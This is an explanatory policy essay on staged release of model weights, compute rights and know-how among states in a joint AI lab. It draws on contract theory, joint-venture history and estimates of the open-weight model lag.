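# Gradual vesting of access to jointly developed AI models and know-how

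## What vesting is and what a joint AI lab could release

Gradual vesting of access is a possible rule for sharing the results of an AI project that several states run together. Each member state earns access in steps, by staying in the project and keeping to its terms, instead of receiving everything when it joins. If it leaves or breaks the terms, it loses whatever it has not yet earned. The idea comes from employee share plans. No published proposal appears to apply it to a joint AI project, so the arguments for and against it have to draw on contract theory, evidence from employment and past cases of states sharing technology.

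Cost is the main reason for states to consider such a project. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. They also project that the cost of a leading training run, the computation that produces a model, will rise from about half a billion dollars in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though they ask readers to treat these figures with caution. States that pool money and chips for such a run have to agree on who gets the result and when.

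### Vesting in an employee's share grant

An engineer who joins a company might receive a grant of 4,800 shares that vests over four years with a one-year cliff. A share has vested once she can keep it even if she leaves. The cliff is an initial period in which nothing vests. On her first anniversary, a quarter of the grant, 1,200 shares, vests at once, and the other 3,600 vest at 100 a month over the next three years.

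| She leaves after | She owns | She forfeits |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 0 shares | 4,800 shares |
| 12 months | 1,200 shares | 3,600 shares |
| 30 months | 3,000 shares | 1,800 shares |

The engineer receives 1,200 shares for completing her twelfth month but only 100 for completing her thirtieth. An engineer who is thinking of leaving therefore has a much stronger reason to stay just before the cliff than just after it.

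The monthly portions make up a graded schedule, in which shares vest in steps instead of all at once. If she leaves or breaks the rules of the plan, she loses the shares that have not vested, which is called forfeiture. Some contracts also provide for acceleration, in which her remaining shares vest early if, for example, another firm buys the company, or buys it and then dismisses her. A clawback lets the company recover shares that have already vested, or the money she made by selling them, usually because of misconduct or because the accounts behind the award turned out to be wrong. Forfeiture is fairly easy for a company to carry out, since the shares were never fully hers. A clawback is harder because the company has to recover something from a person who owns it and may have spent it.

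Companies write grants this way for several reasons. The cliff works as a trial period, so someone who proves a bad hire within months leaves without any shares. Because the rest vest gradually, an employee who leaves in any given month gives up the shares that have not yet vested, though how far this keeps people in their jobs is a question for the evidence on equity and pensions. Such grants also let a young company with little cash pay employees partly in promised shares. Acceleration mainly protects the employee, because without it a buyer of the company could save money by dismissing her shortly before her shares vested.

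### Two designs for a joint AI lab

A joint AI lab is a project in which several states fund, govern and share the results of advanced AI development. Abecassis and colleagues know of no direct precedent for one. Two written designs suggest what one might look like, and their clearest difference is whether the United States takes part.

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought as work in progress, the philosopher William MacAskill sets out a design centred on the United States. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental body that built a worldwide network of communications satellites. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share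 intelligence with one another; and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Companies and other countries could join by buying equity and accepting the rules. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that agree to stop training their own frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages.

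A member would get a share of the profits in proportion to its investment, a vote in proportion to its equity, and the right to buy the most advanced chips. It would also get what any country in good standing gets, including paid access to the models the organisation opens up and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would not be entitled to the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model. MacAskill would encrypt them and give each founder only a part. He lists releasing the weights among the "major decisions", which need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

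The requirement that six of the nine founders agree could become the only check on the United States if it wanted to release the weights. Companies would hold equity without votes, so if they bought all of the 23% on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that carry votes, or just over two thirds. MacAskill's draft treaty text, at the end of the note, omits the requirement.

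His design does schedule the sale of equity in stages, but it does so to finance successive training runs. Buyers pay for each portion rather than earning it by staying.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the other design, the *Blueprint* of Abecassis and colleagues, in November 2025. Its members would be "AI bridge powers", countries with research talent, data and computing capacity but without the scale to sustain frontier development alone. The memo doesn't list them, but its definition excludes the United States and China. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026), a follow-up involving one of the *Blueprint*'s contributors, proposes starting with a small group of countries that contribute different resources. In its example, Sweden could offer low-carbon power and research talent while others bring more chips.

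Members of this partnership would have guaranteed, cheap access to the jointly developed models, licences that let their own companies build on them, and regular reports of research findings. Abecassis and colleagues also want any agreement to include sharing the intellectual property that members develop together, including patents and industrial secrets. That is a large promise because, as they point out, leading AI companies protect their methods mostly by keeping them secret.

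Abecassis and colleagues suggest scaling each member's licensing rights and access to its contribution, following the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where members contribute in proportion. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for the members, release them openly, or combine these approaches. The memo assumes licensing only as an illustration.

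Neither design has a schedule on which access to the models would vest. The closest either comes is scaling access to contribution, which only loosely resembles vesting because access depends on how much a member gives rather than how long it has stayed or how it has behaved.

### Whether the lab can take back what it has released

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Abecassis et al., 2025) describes two ways a joint lab could give member states a model it has trained, and leaves the choice to the founders. The lab could offer hosted access, letting users in member states reach the model over a network, or it could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each state, which could then adapt the model and offer access at home. This choice matters for vesting because the lab can end some forms of access at will but not others. A lab could also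 release the know-how to build the next model, and compute rights, meaning time on its computers.

Hosted access means using a model that runs on machines the lab controls, without receiving the weights. Such access can end quickly, as it did in June 2026. On 2 June, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount, the American company Anthropic opened Claude Mythos 5, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, to European users including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary ordered the company to suspend access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, for "any foreign national". According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company cut off all its customers because complying selectively would have been difficult. The government then allowed a group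 of approved organisations to use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

Hosted access suits vesting in a joint lab well, since the lab can grant it, limit it to certain users and withdraw it. But in this episode the order came from a government, and the company had no part in the decision. In a joint lab, the host state's government would be best placed to do the same. The host state is the member that has most of the staff, chips and models on its territory or under its control.

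Compute rights, an entitlement to a share of the lab's chips or computing time, work in much the same way as long as the chips stay with the lab. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) says one advantage of cloud computing is that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. The paper notes that a provider can also hand over physical chips, but the lab cannot switch off a machine in a member's own data centre unless it has built in a way to do so. Whether a compute right can be revoked therefore depends on where the chips are and who can switch them off. MacAskill would put half of the project's computing capacity in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leadership of every founder could use.

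Weights are different because they are stored in a file that a state can copy, so the lab could never be sure that a departing member had deleted every copy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them for anyone to download. A copy given to one government under guard is less exposed than a public release, but the lab would be no more able to recall it from that government.

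A state also needs hardware to use the weights it holds. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) advises countries that rely on openly published models to keep the weights they have lawfully obtained and the capacity to run them, and not to count on continued access through somebody else's channel. That capacity is expensive. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends configurations of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that AI runs on, for its open model Kimi K3. A member that left the lab with the weights but without the machines would still depend on someone else to run the model, possibly the lab itself.

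Know-how is the training methods, data recipes and engineering experience that a developer needs to build the next model. Dennis and colleagues include the code, the model's architecture, the software and hardware used, and the procedures for adapting a model after its main training. But much of it is in the heads of the people who did the work, and a lab cannot ask them to unlearn it. Dennis and colleagues find that shared training information often has little practical effect where the recipient lacks chips and good data. Know-how probably keeps its value longer than any one set of weights, because it helps in building the next model.

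Most terms of the engineer's contract therefore have a counterpart in a joint lab. The lab can set a cliff, release things in steps, and enforce forfeiture by not handing over what it still holds. It can claw back only hosted access and compute rights on its own machines. A treaty could provide for acceleration by entitling every member to everything at once if the host state shut the others out, but by then the host would have the machines.

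### Enforcement without a court

Even the parts of vesting that carry over to a joint lab would work differently there. A share is a legal claim, and it has value because the company, any buyer and ultimately a court recognise the person who holds it. If the engineer leaves after eleven months, she gains nothing by insisting that 1,200 shares are hers. If she stays through month twelve and the company refuses to deliver them, she can sue. Model weights run on any suitable machine, whoever has a legal right to them, so a state that keeps them in breach of its promises can still use them fully.

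States have no court comparable to the one the engineer can use. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Dennis and colleagues contrast domestic law, which judges can enforce, with international commitments, which often lack strong means of enforcement. They are writing about rich states that promise to share the benefits of AI and may not deliver, but a member waiting for its next block of access to vest has the same worry.

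Under MacAskill's proposal, members would enforce the agreement by vote instead of through a court, backed by the threat of exclusion from AI-related trade. He lists enforcement among the major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could block any measure against itself, and it would also host half the computers. To guard against American defection, he proposes kill switches and divided encryption of the weights.

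States that set up a joint AI lab have three options. They could release weights, know-how and compute rights to each member in stages, in the hope that members still waiting for more will have reason to stay and keep the rules. They could give every member full access from the first day, on the grounds that a partner who has to wait remains dependent on whoever controls the release. Or they could keep the weights in shared custody permanently, so that no member could use or copy them without the consent of others.

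## The case for releasing access in stages

The case for staged release is that a joint AI lab cannot take back weights or know-how it has shared, but it can withhold what it has not yet released. A government that received everything on joining would lose little by leaving later, apart from its place in future projects. Under staged release, it would also lose any models or training methods it had not yet received, so the more it was still due, the more it would lose by leaving.

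Economists call an agreement of this kind a relational contract, which Gibbons and Henderson (2016) describe as "collaboration sustained by the shadow of the future". Members do not have to be especially trustworthy for it to work. The agreement lasts as long as staying is worth at least as much to each member as leaving with what it already holds. This requirement is the stay condition.

### Why the tempted party should receive its benefits late

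One way to meet the stay condition is backloading, which gives the party tempted to quit more of its benefits later. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, proved a general result about backloading when a principal and an agent deal with each other repeatedly. The principal may refuse further dealings but always keeps to what it has agreed for the current period, while the agent can break the current agreement and pocket the gains. Ray shows that every efficient agreement the agent would actually keep, however hard its early terms, reaches after a limited time the terms that are best for the agent out of all such agreements.

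Ray's example of an employer and an employee shows why. The employer pays the employee at each date, and the employee can take the money and shirk. Suppose the employer still makes a profit in later years because the employee's later terms are worse than they could be. The employer could promise the employee some of that profit. The employee would then lose more by shirking today, so the employer could rely on him to work longer hours now, and the extra work would be worth more to the employer than the promised profit. Both would be better off, so an agreement is inefficient unless it gives the employee the best later terms available.

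If a borrower can refuse to repay, the lender starts with small loans and takes everything the loans earn. It lends more at each date and finally settles on larger loans with terms that leave the surplus with the borrower. For a joint lab, the equivalent would be small early releases with heavy duties, followed by fuller releases on easier terms.

In Ray's model, postponing the agent's benefits achieves nothing if the parties value the future so highly that the agent has no wish to break even the ideal agreement. An agent with enough bargaining power to dictate terms gets its best terms from the first day. States that found a lab as equals might therefore agree on little backloading among themselves and ask for more of it from countries that join later. Ray also assumes that the principal honours the current period's agreement, but members could not take for granted that a host state would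 do so.

The conclusion is similar when courts offer only limited protection. In *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) study a buyer and a seller who can recover only limited damages from each other. A seller with high costs may pose as a low-cost one, collect generous early payments and then break the contract, a strategy they call "take-the-money-and-run". The buyer's best defence is to pay later and start with small orders that grow. The paper cites the Channel Tunnel as an example of the danger, since critics objected that the original arrangement paid out too much too early.

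### Teaching someone who can leave

Ray's theorem does not determine how much to hand over at each step when the benefit is knowledge that the recipient keeps. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) answers this question for an expert who trains a novice. The expert can teach at any speed, at no cost to herself. The novice starts with no knowledge or money and cannot borrow. With a stock of knowledge X, he produces and owns output f(X) in every period. He can leave at any time with everything he has learned and saved, and no court will enforce promises about future lessons or payments. Both value a payoff one period from now at d times the same payoff today, where the discount factor d lies between 0 and 1.

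If the expert teaches everything at once, the novice produces the full output f(1) in every period from then on, which is worth f(1)/(1 − d) today. No schedule creates more total value. But the expert receives nothing, because the novice has no money at the start and no reason to pay afterwards.

The expert does better by teaching in two steps. In the first period she gives the novice some knowledge, X₁, for free, and in the second she offers the rest for a payment. He cannot pay more than his first period's output plus interest, f(X₁)/d, where d is the discount factor. He also won't pay more than the value of the extra output the remaining knowledge brings forever, [f(1) − f(X₁)]/(1 − d). Teaching him more in the first period raises what he can pay but lowers what he is willing to pay. The expert does best when the two amounts are equal, which happens when f(X₁) = d × f(1). With a discount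 factor of 0.85, the novice can produce 85% of full output after the first lesson. He then pays the equivalent of one period's full output for the knowledge that adds the remaining 15%.

An expert who can choose any number of steps will usually want more than two. Garicano and Rayo prove that the schedule that earns her the most always has the same form. The novice hands over all his output until his training ends. All the knowledge reaches him in the end, and in a limited time. In every period of training the stay condition holds exactly, so that he gains nothing by leaving and nothing by staying. If training takes T periods, these facts fix his output in each period t:

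f(X_t) = d^(T−t) × f(1)

If the expert chooses a schedule of T periods, she receives T − 1 payments, each worth d^(T−1) × f(1) when valued from the first day. A longer schedule brings more payments but makes each one worth less. Her best length is roughly 1 + 1/|ln d| periods. At that length, the free first lesson enables about 1/e of full output, or 37%, whatever the discount factor d. Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the "1/e rule" in the *American Economic Review* version of *Relational knowledge transfers*.

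With d = 0.85, the expert's total income is 2.22 times the full output of one period if training takes six periods, 2.26 times if it takes seven and 2.24 times if it takes eight. She therefore chooses seven. If full output is 100 per period, the schedule looks like this:

| Period | Novice's output | Payment to the expert | Left for the novice to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
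| 3 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| 4 | 61 | 61 | 0 |
| 5 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| 6 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 onwards | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Each payment is the previous period's output plus interest. At the start of the fourth period, for instance, the novice can produce 52 per period and has savings of 61. If he leaves, his future output is worth 348 at that point, for a total of 409 with his savings. If he stays, he spends nothing for three more periods and then gets 100 per period forever. That is worth 667 in the seventh period and 409 in the fourth, so he is just willing to stay.

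The steps also grow, from about 7 points of output at first to 15 at the end. With equal steps, like the monthly blocks in the engineer's share plan, the novice would at some point prefer to leave, because each step would be worth the same to him while the output he gave up for it kept growing. A lab that released access in equal steps would have its weakest hold on a member late in the schedule, when the member could do the most on its own.

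### What the delay costs and who gains from it

The novice could have produced full output from the first day, so everything below 100 in the first six periods is lost. With d = 0.85 and seven periods, the loss comes to 28% of the total value of the knowledge. Shorter schedules lose much less:

| Schedule | Lost to delay | Expert receives | Novice keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 0% | 0% | 100% |
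| Two periods | 2% | 13% | 85% |
| Three periods | 6% | 22% | 72% |
| Seven periods | 28% | 34% | 38% |

The expert prefers seven periods because that length gives her the largest share. If both are more patient, training gets longer and the total loss rises, because the novice will accept slower teaching and the expert is more willing to wait for one more payment. By the same formulas, the loss under the expert's preferred schedule is at least a quarter of the value of the knowledge, however patient they both are.

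Garicano and Rayo also work out the schedule that creates the most total value while letting the expert cover a fixed cost of teaching. It has the same form but is shorter, because it ends as soon as she has recovered that cost. With d = 0.85, two periods are enough if the cost is at most 0.85 of one period's full output, and three are enough if it is at most about 1.4 periods' output. Here patience shortens the training, because a patient novice will pay more at each step and the expert recovers her cost sooner.

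For a lab that its members own together, this second schedule is the better guide. It supports withholding some access, but only as much as the lab needs to secure what members still owe it. A state or company that controlled the release and profited from the others' dependence would have the same reasons as the expert to prolong the schedule, and it might also ask for too much in return. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, find that an apprentice who is free to leave works inefficiently hard for low or no wages in exchange for training.

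Some of the waiting would happen even without staged release. Garicano and Rayo assume that the novice can absorb everything in one sitting, which no engineering team can do with the methods behind a large AI model. *Working to learn* (Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2021) adds a limit on how fast the novice can learn. Every efficient contract then begins with the novice learning as fast as he can, and the master slows him down only afterwards. Even when masters compete for apprentices, the slow phase never disappears entirely, because the novice wants to spend early. The master pays him more than he produces at first, and holding back the last lessons gives him a reason to stay and work off the debt. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a novice with no wish to spend early would prefer a shorter training at full speed throughout. Most states with a budget large enough to join an AI lab can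 borrow, so they would have less use for the slow phase.

### How money, rivalry and control of an asset change the schedule

Garicano and Rayo vary their assumptions one at a time, and several of the variations bear directly on a joint lab.

A novice whose savings cover the full value of the knowledge can buy all of it on the first day. If his savings are below about 37% of that value, the expert takes the money and teaches no faster than if he had none. Above that point, extra money buys a larger first lesson. A member's entry fee would thus speed up its access only if the fee were large compared with what the models and methods are worth to that member. If advanced AI turns out to be as valuable as the founders of such a lab would hope, even a rich state's contribution might be far too small.

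A novice who can already produce more than 37% of full output on his own receives nothing free at the start. With d = 0.85, someone who begins at 61% would in effect join the schedule at its fourth row and finish training three periods later. Similarly, states that can already run good open models would need less from the lab to reach the frontier, and the lab would have less to hold back.

The expert may also gain or lose from the novice's progress. If the two compete for the same customers, every lesson creates a stronger rival, so she teaches more slowly and starts with less. If the novice's success helps her, as when a junior partner adds to the reputation of a law firm, she teaches faster. A third possibility is that the knowledge works best with something she controls, such as a factory or a trademark, so that a novice who leaves can use only part of it. Their formulas give the following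 schedules for d = 0.85:

| Situation | Periods of training | Output after the first lesson |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the expert | 7 | 38% |
| Each unit the novice produces costs the expert a quarter of a unit | 9 | 27% |
| Each unit the novice produces costs the expert half a unit | 14 | 12% |
| Each unit the novice produces brings the expert half a unit | 5 | 52% |
| Without the expert's asset, the novice can produce only half as much | 4 | 61% |

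As the expert's loss approaches the novice's full gain, the training time grows without limit. Member states of a joint AI lab would often be commercial competitors, and some might worry about each other's armed forces. The closer they were to pure rivals, the longer a state in the expert's position would want to make the others wait. The same reasoning favours quick release among allies who gain from each other's strength.

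The last row matters most for the design of a lab. If a departing member could not fully use its knowledge without the lab, the lab could release that knowledge sooner. Computing power is the obvious way to create this dependence, since weights are of little use without the chips to run them. Engineering support and regular updates might work the same way. Members would get the knowledge earlier but stay dependent for longer. In the model, the expert never gives up the asset, and after training ends the novice keeps paying her to use it, at half of his output in the example. A lab that relied on control of the chips would therefore be combining vesting with a permanent form of custody.

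Competition among experts helps the novice. Garicano and Rayo examine it only for contracts of up to two periods, and they assume the terms that suit the experts best. Even so, with d = 0.85, a novice whose savings exceed 0.85 of one period's full output learns everything at once. An expert without competitors would demand the full value of the knowledge, nearly seven periods' output, to teach it all at once. A lab faces this kind of competition whenever a member could get a comparable model from an American or Chinese company.

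### Danone and Wahaha

Garicano and Rayo apply their model to international joint ventures, in which a firm from a rich country often supplies technology and receives a stream of cash from a local partner. Their main example is the venture that the French food company Danone set up in 1996 with Hangzhou Wahaha, a Chinese maker of milk drinks for children. Danone wanted to profit from the growing Chinese market, and Wahaha wanted to learn Danone's technology. The venture came to supply 5–6% of Danone's operating profits.

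By 2007 Wahaha could make all the drinks on its own. Danone accused it of running a parallel business that sold yoghurt and drinks to the venture's customers and earned as much as the venture. Wahaha's chairman, Mr Zong, accused Danone of trying to take over parts of his group that lay outside the venture. Danone had the stronger formal case because it owned 51%, but Mr Zong was the venture's chairman and general manager, and the venture's workers sided with him. In December 2007 an arbitration commission in Wahaha's home city ended the agreement that would have transferred the trademark to the venture, and a court there rejected Danone's appeal in August 2008. In autumn 2009, after a ruling by arbitrators in Stockholm, the companies reached a settlement that left the intellectual property with Wahaha and gave Danone $300 million.

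Garicano and Rayo conclude that Danone relied on its legal rights when it should have asked what each side still had to offer the other. They think it should have limited from the start what Wahaha could do alone, above all by securing the trademark. A teaching case from the Rotterdam School of Management supports the emphasis on the trademark, since it traces the first quarrel to the transfer of the brand. The break fits the model, in which a novice has no reason to keep paying once he has learned everything. By then Danone had drawn profits from the venture for a decade, and its mistake was to expect the payments to continue. But this is a single case, which Garicano and Rayo chose to illustrate their theory. Local courts that favoured a local company, and a quarrel over the brand, might have wrecked the venture at any stage of the teaching.

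*Joint Venture Breakup and the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Van Long, Soubeyran and Soubeyran, 2009) describes how the South Korean company Daewoo agreed in 1979 to train workers for Desh Garment, in Bangladesh, in exchange for 8% of its revenue. Desh cancelled the agreement in June 1981, once its staff had learned enough. Its output rose from 43,000 shirts in 1980 to 2.3 million in 1987. Then 115 of the 130 workers whom Daewoo had trained left Desh to start their own firms. A joint AI lab would have the same two problems, because a government could leave once it had learned enough, and the engineers it had seconded to the lab could resign from their government jobs.

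Van Long and colleagues model a local firm that can quit without penalty but cannot borrow. The foreign firm responds by transferring its technology more slowly, transferring less of it in total, and paying the local firm to stay longer. In the model, a new product eventually makes the old one worthless, so the gain from quitting rises while the local firm is learning and later falls as that date approaches. AI models go out of date quickly, so a member that left with one would have to use it soon, and a lab with a better model almost ready would have some protection against departures.

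### Doubtful buyers and reluctant teachers

Staged release can also help when members have plenty of money but do not know what they are buying. A seller of information can prove its worth only by revealing it, and the buyer then has no reason to pay. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) analyses a version of this problem in which a firm considers hiring an agent who may or may not be competent for a project, and the agent sells proof of her competence. It can be best for her to give away part of the evidence at the start and sell the rest "in dribs and drabs". She still captures only part of its value, although a third party can help her capture the maximum.

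Garicano and Rayo point out that their novice learns slowly because he cannot pay, while the buyer in *Selling Information* learns slowly because he does not know what the information is worth. A government asked to put billions into a lab might well be in the buyer's position, able to pay but unable to judge a secret training method in advance. An early release of a modest model would let the government check the lab's work before paying for the next model. If the members contributed know-how of their own, the lab could check it in the same way.

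In all these cases the teacher wants to teach and fears only that the learner will leave. In a joint lab, the member with the most advanced know-how may not want to teach at all, since every other member it trains could become a competitor. Kuang, Liu and Wei (2025) study this problem in *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers*, where an expert loses income as a novice improves, and a third party, such as an employer or a government, gains from the novice's progress and is willing to pay for it. Neither the expert nor the payer can commit in advance. This may be closer to a joint lab than the apprenticeship is, with the members together as the payer and the leading state or company as the expert.

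The payer's best contract starts with as much free teaching as the expert will agree to. Each later payment covers all the income the expert will ever lose because of the previous lesson, and the expert then gives another lesson worth exactly that payment to the payer. Teaching can never stop completely, because if both sides knew that a certain lesson was the last, the payer would have no reason to pay for it afterwards and the expert would refuse to give it. The same reasoning would then rule out each earlier lesson.

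The novice may never learn everything. Kuang and colleagues illustrate their contract with an example in which the expert's losses grow faster the more the novice knows and the discount factor is 0.8. The novice has 40% of the knowledge after the first lesson, then 50%, 56% and 59%, and never gets beyond 80%, because past that point the expert would lose more from another lesson than it would be worth to the payer. Greater patience speeds up teaching and eventually makes it complete, though never all at once. In Garicano and Rayo's model, where the expert seeks profit, greater patience slows teaching. Whether a stable alliance should expect quicker release therefore depends a good deal on whether the party setting the schedule profits from delay.

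Their main example is Chinese car-making. For decades China allowed foreign car makers in only if they shared technology with a local partner, and it supported them with cheap land, tax relief and government orders. Shanghai's state-backed car maker SAIC formed a venture with Volkswagen in 1984 and another with General Motors in 1997. In 2006 it launched its own brand, Roewe, whose cars buyers generally thought inferior to those of the joint ventures. General Motors was still withholding some of its most valuable technology in 2012, while Volkswagen has since worked with SAIC on electric and self-driving cars. Kuang and colleagues suggest that Europe's steadier relations with China may explain the difference. They base the comparison on one newspaper article and one company press release, published years apart, so it is only suggestive.

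They also find that an expert who is about to retire teaches everything, because the novice can no longer hurt him. The nearest equivalent in a lab would be a model that has already been replaced, since the leading member would lose little by sharing it in full.

### How far states resemble apprentices

None of these economists had AI labs in mind, and a state that joins one differs from an apprentice because it pays from the start, owns a share of what the lab builds, and may have helped build it. Garicano and Rayo's expert withholds knowledge she already has so that the novice will pay for it. If all the members of a joint lab had paid in full and had nothing further to contribute, delaying access would keep them from using their own property and bring them no benefit.

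Staged release makes more sense when members still owe something, such as next year's money, more chips, or staff whom the lab needs for the following model. They may also owe restraint. An apprentice who leaves early harms his teacher only by failing to pay, whereas a state that leaves a lab might use a model for weapons, sell it or let it leak. A state gives up these uses each year that it keeps to the rules, so its restraint is a contribution too, and the stay condition limits how much of it the lab can ask for. Just as an apprentice won't pay more than the next lesson is worth to him, a state will accept inspections and restrictions only while the burden is smaller than the benefit it expects to receive.

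That limit falls to zero after the final release. Apprenticeships end because the expert has only so much to teach. A schedule with an end date would likewise leave the lab with members who hold everything and no longer gain by obeying. A lab that keeps building new models can avoid this with a rolling release, which has no end date. Each new model or technique starts its own vesting period, so members are always waiting for something. This works only if the lab stays far enough ahead for its next model to be worth waiting for, but a member that has received enough know-how may be able to build a comparable one itself.

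A lab also could not rely on the exact balance in Garicano and Rayo's schedule. Their novice stays although he would do just as well by leaving, which is possible because everyone in their model knows what the knowledge is worth. A government that thought an AI model's military value was slightly higher than the lab did would prefer to leave. The lab would therefore have to hold back more than the formula requires, and its members would lose more from delay.

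Vesting also does not restrain the host state, which has the lab's work within its reach from the first day. Ray's theorem applies equally to the host, which is also a tempted party in his terms. In an earlier model he cites, by Thomas and Worrall, a government can seize a foreign investor's assets, and the benefits likewise shift over time towards the government. To apply the principle evenly, the other members would have to hold something back from the host. They could pay in instalments, or supply chips and specialist equipment year by year, so that a host that shut them out would lose the rest. The staged share sales in MacAskill's plan could also give the United States a reason to keep its promises.

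## The case for full access from the first day

Middle-sized states would join a joint AI lab mostly to stop depending on models that others control. The objection to staged release is that, until its access vested, a member would depend on the partners who control the release instead.

The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues contains the fullest version of this worry about dependence. It does not discuss vesting, so the case for full access from the first day extends its reasoning.

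### Dependence on a supplier and on partners

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a state without frontier models of its own has to choose between dependency and weakness. If it buys American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government could copy sensitive data, degrade the service, cut it off or hold back the best models. The supplier's values would also shape everything the state builds on the model. If the state avoids these systems, it falls behind others in productivity, science and military power. They add that dependence is worse for governments than for companies, because a company can change suppliers but citizens cannot opt out of the tax office or the public health service.

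A member waiting for its access to vest would face the same choice. Suppose a government wants to run its tax administration on the lab's model, and the weights are due in the third year. Until then, it must buy a foreign system or go without. If it buys one, it will have built its software and trained its staff around that system by the time the weights arrive.

Abecassis and colleagues themselves argue that partners may still be safer than a foreign supplier, because a single state meets little resistance at home when it restricts access, whereas member states with different interests would find it harder to keep withholding it from everyone. How far this reassures a waiting member depends on how votes are divided. The United States would hold 52% in MacAskill's plan, while a partnership of middle powers might have no dominant member. A vesting schedule also needs a body that can rule that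 a member has broken the terms and must forfeit access. This would give the partners a regular procedure for shutting out one member, which is easier to agree on than shutting out everyone.

### Shared secrets and access in proportion

Abecassis and colleagues would protect the intellectual property that members bring with them. Among the jointly developed property that members share, industrial secrets matter more than patents, because patents are already public and sharing them only gives members permission to use them. Sharing secrets gives members technical knowledge that few people have. An agreement that covered only patents would teach them little about how to build a leading model.

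If members share their secrets, a training method they develop together belongs to all of them from the start. A member whose engineers helped develop it would have a strong claim to use it at once, and those engineers would already know it.

The memo also proposes scaling access to contribution, so a member that supplied a tenth of the resources would get a smaller share from the first day, whereas a vesting schedule would give it a full share after several years. Computing time and licence income are easy to divide this way. Model weights are harder, because a tenth of the file is useless on its own. The lab would have to vary the licence instead, for example by limiting how many of a member's companies could build on the model. A small contributor would then hold a complete copy, and the lab would have only its promise to stay within the licence.

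### How quickly weights go out of date

Weights lose value while a partner waits for them, because newer models soon overtake the old ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by three months on average. In May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

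Later measurements fall on both sides of that figure. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Cyber skills spread more slowly. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that the best open-weight model matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

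*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as D − T, where D is the date an open model is released and T is the date a closed model first scored at least as high. In June 2026 the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, a score a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60. The lag measures how old the open model's abilities are, not how long open models will need to reach 60. Anyone who uses it to predict when free models will match a new model has to assume that it stays about the same.

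Test scores may also overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may exaggerate the gap for Chinese models, because testers may use outside hosting companies that serve the models badly. If the factor of two applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months.

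Evidence about usefulness suggests a similar range. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the celebrated open model of January 2025, but that the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay closed developers. The research firm RedMonk found that open models became "good enough" between April and July 2026, according to @IT's Japanese article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. RedMonk compared them with two closed models from November 2025, which implies a delay of five to eight months.

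The table shows how far ahead of or behind the best free model a joint lab's model would be when a member received its weights, assuming the model matched the best closed ones when it was finished.

| Estimate of the lag | At once | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 months ahead | level | 3 months behind | 9 months behind |
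| 4 months (Epoch AI, general ability) | 4 months ahead | 1 month ahead | 2 months behind | 8 months behind |
| 6–7 months (Barry, cyber skills) | 6–7 months ahead | 3–4 months ahead | level or 1 month ahead | 5–6 months behind |
| 8 months (twice Epoch AI's figure) | 8 months ahead | 5 months ahead | 2 months ahead | 4 months behind |

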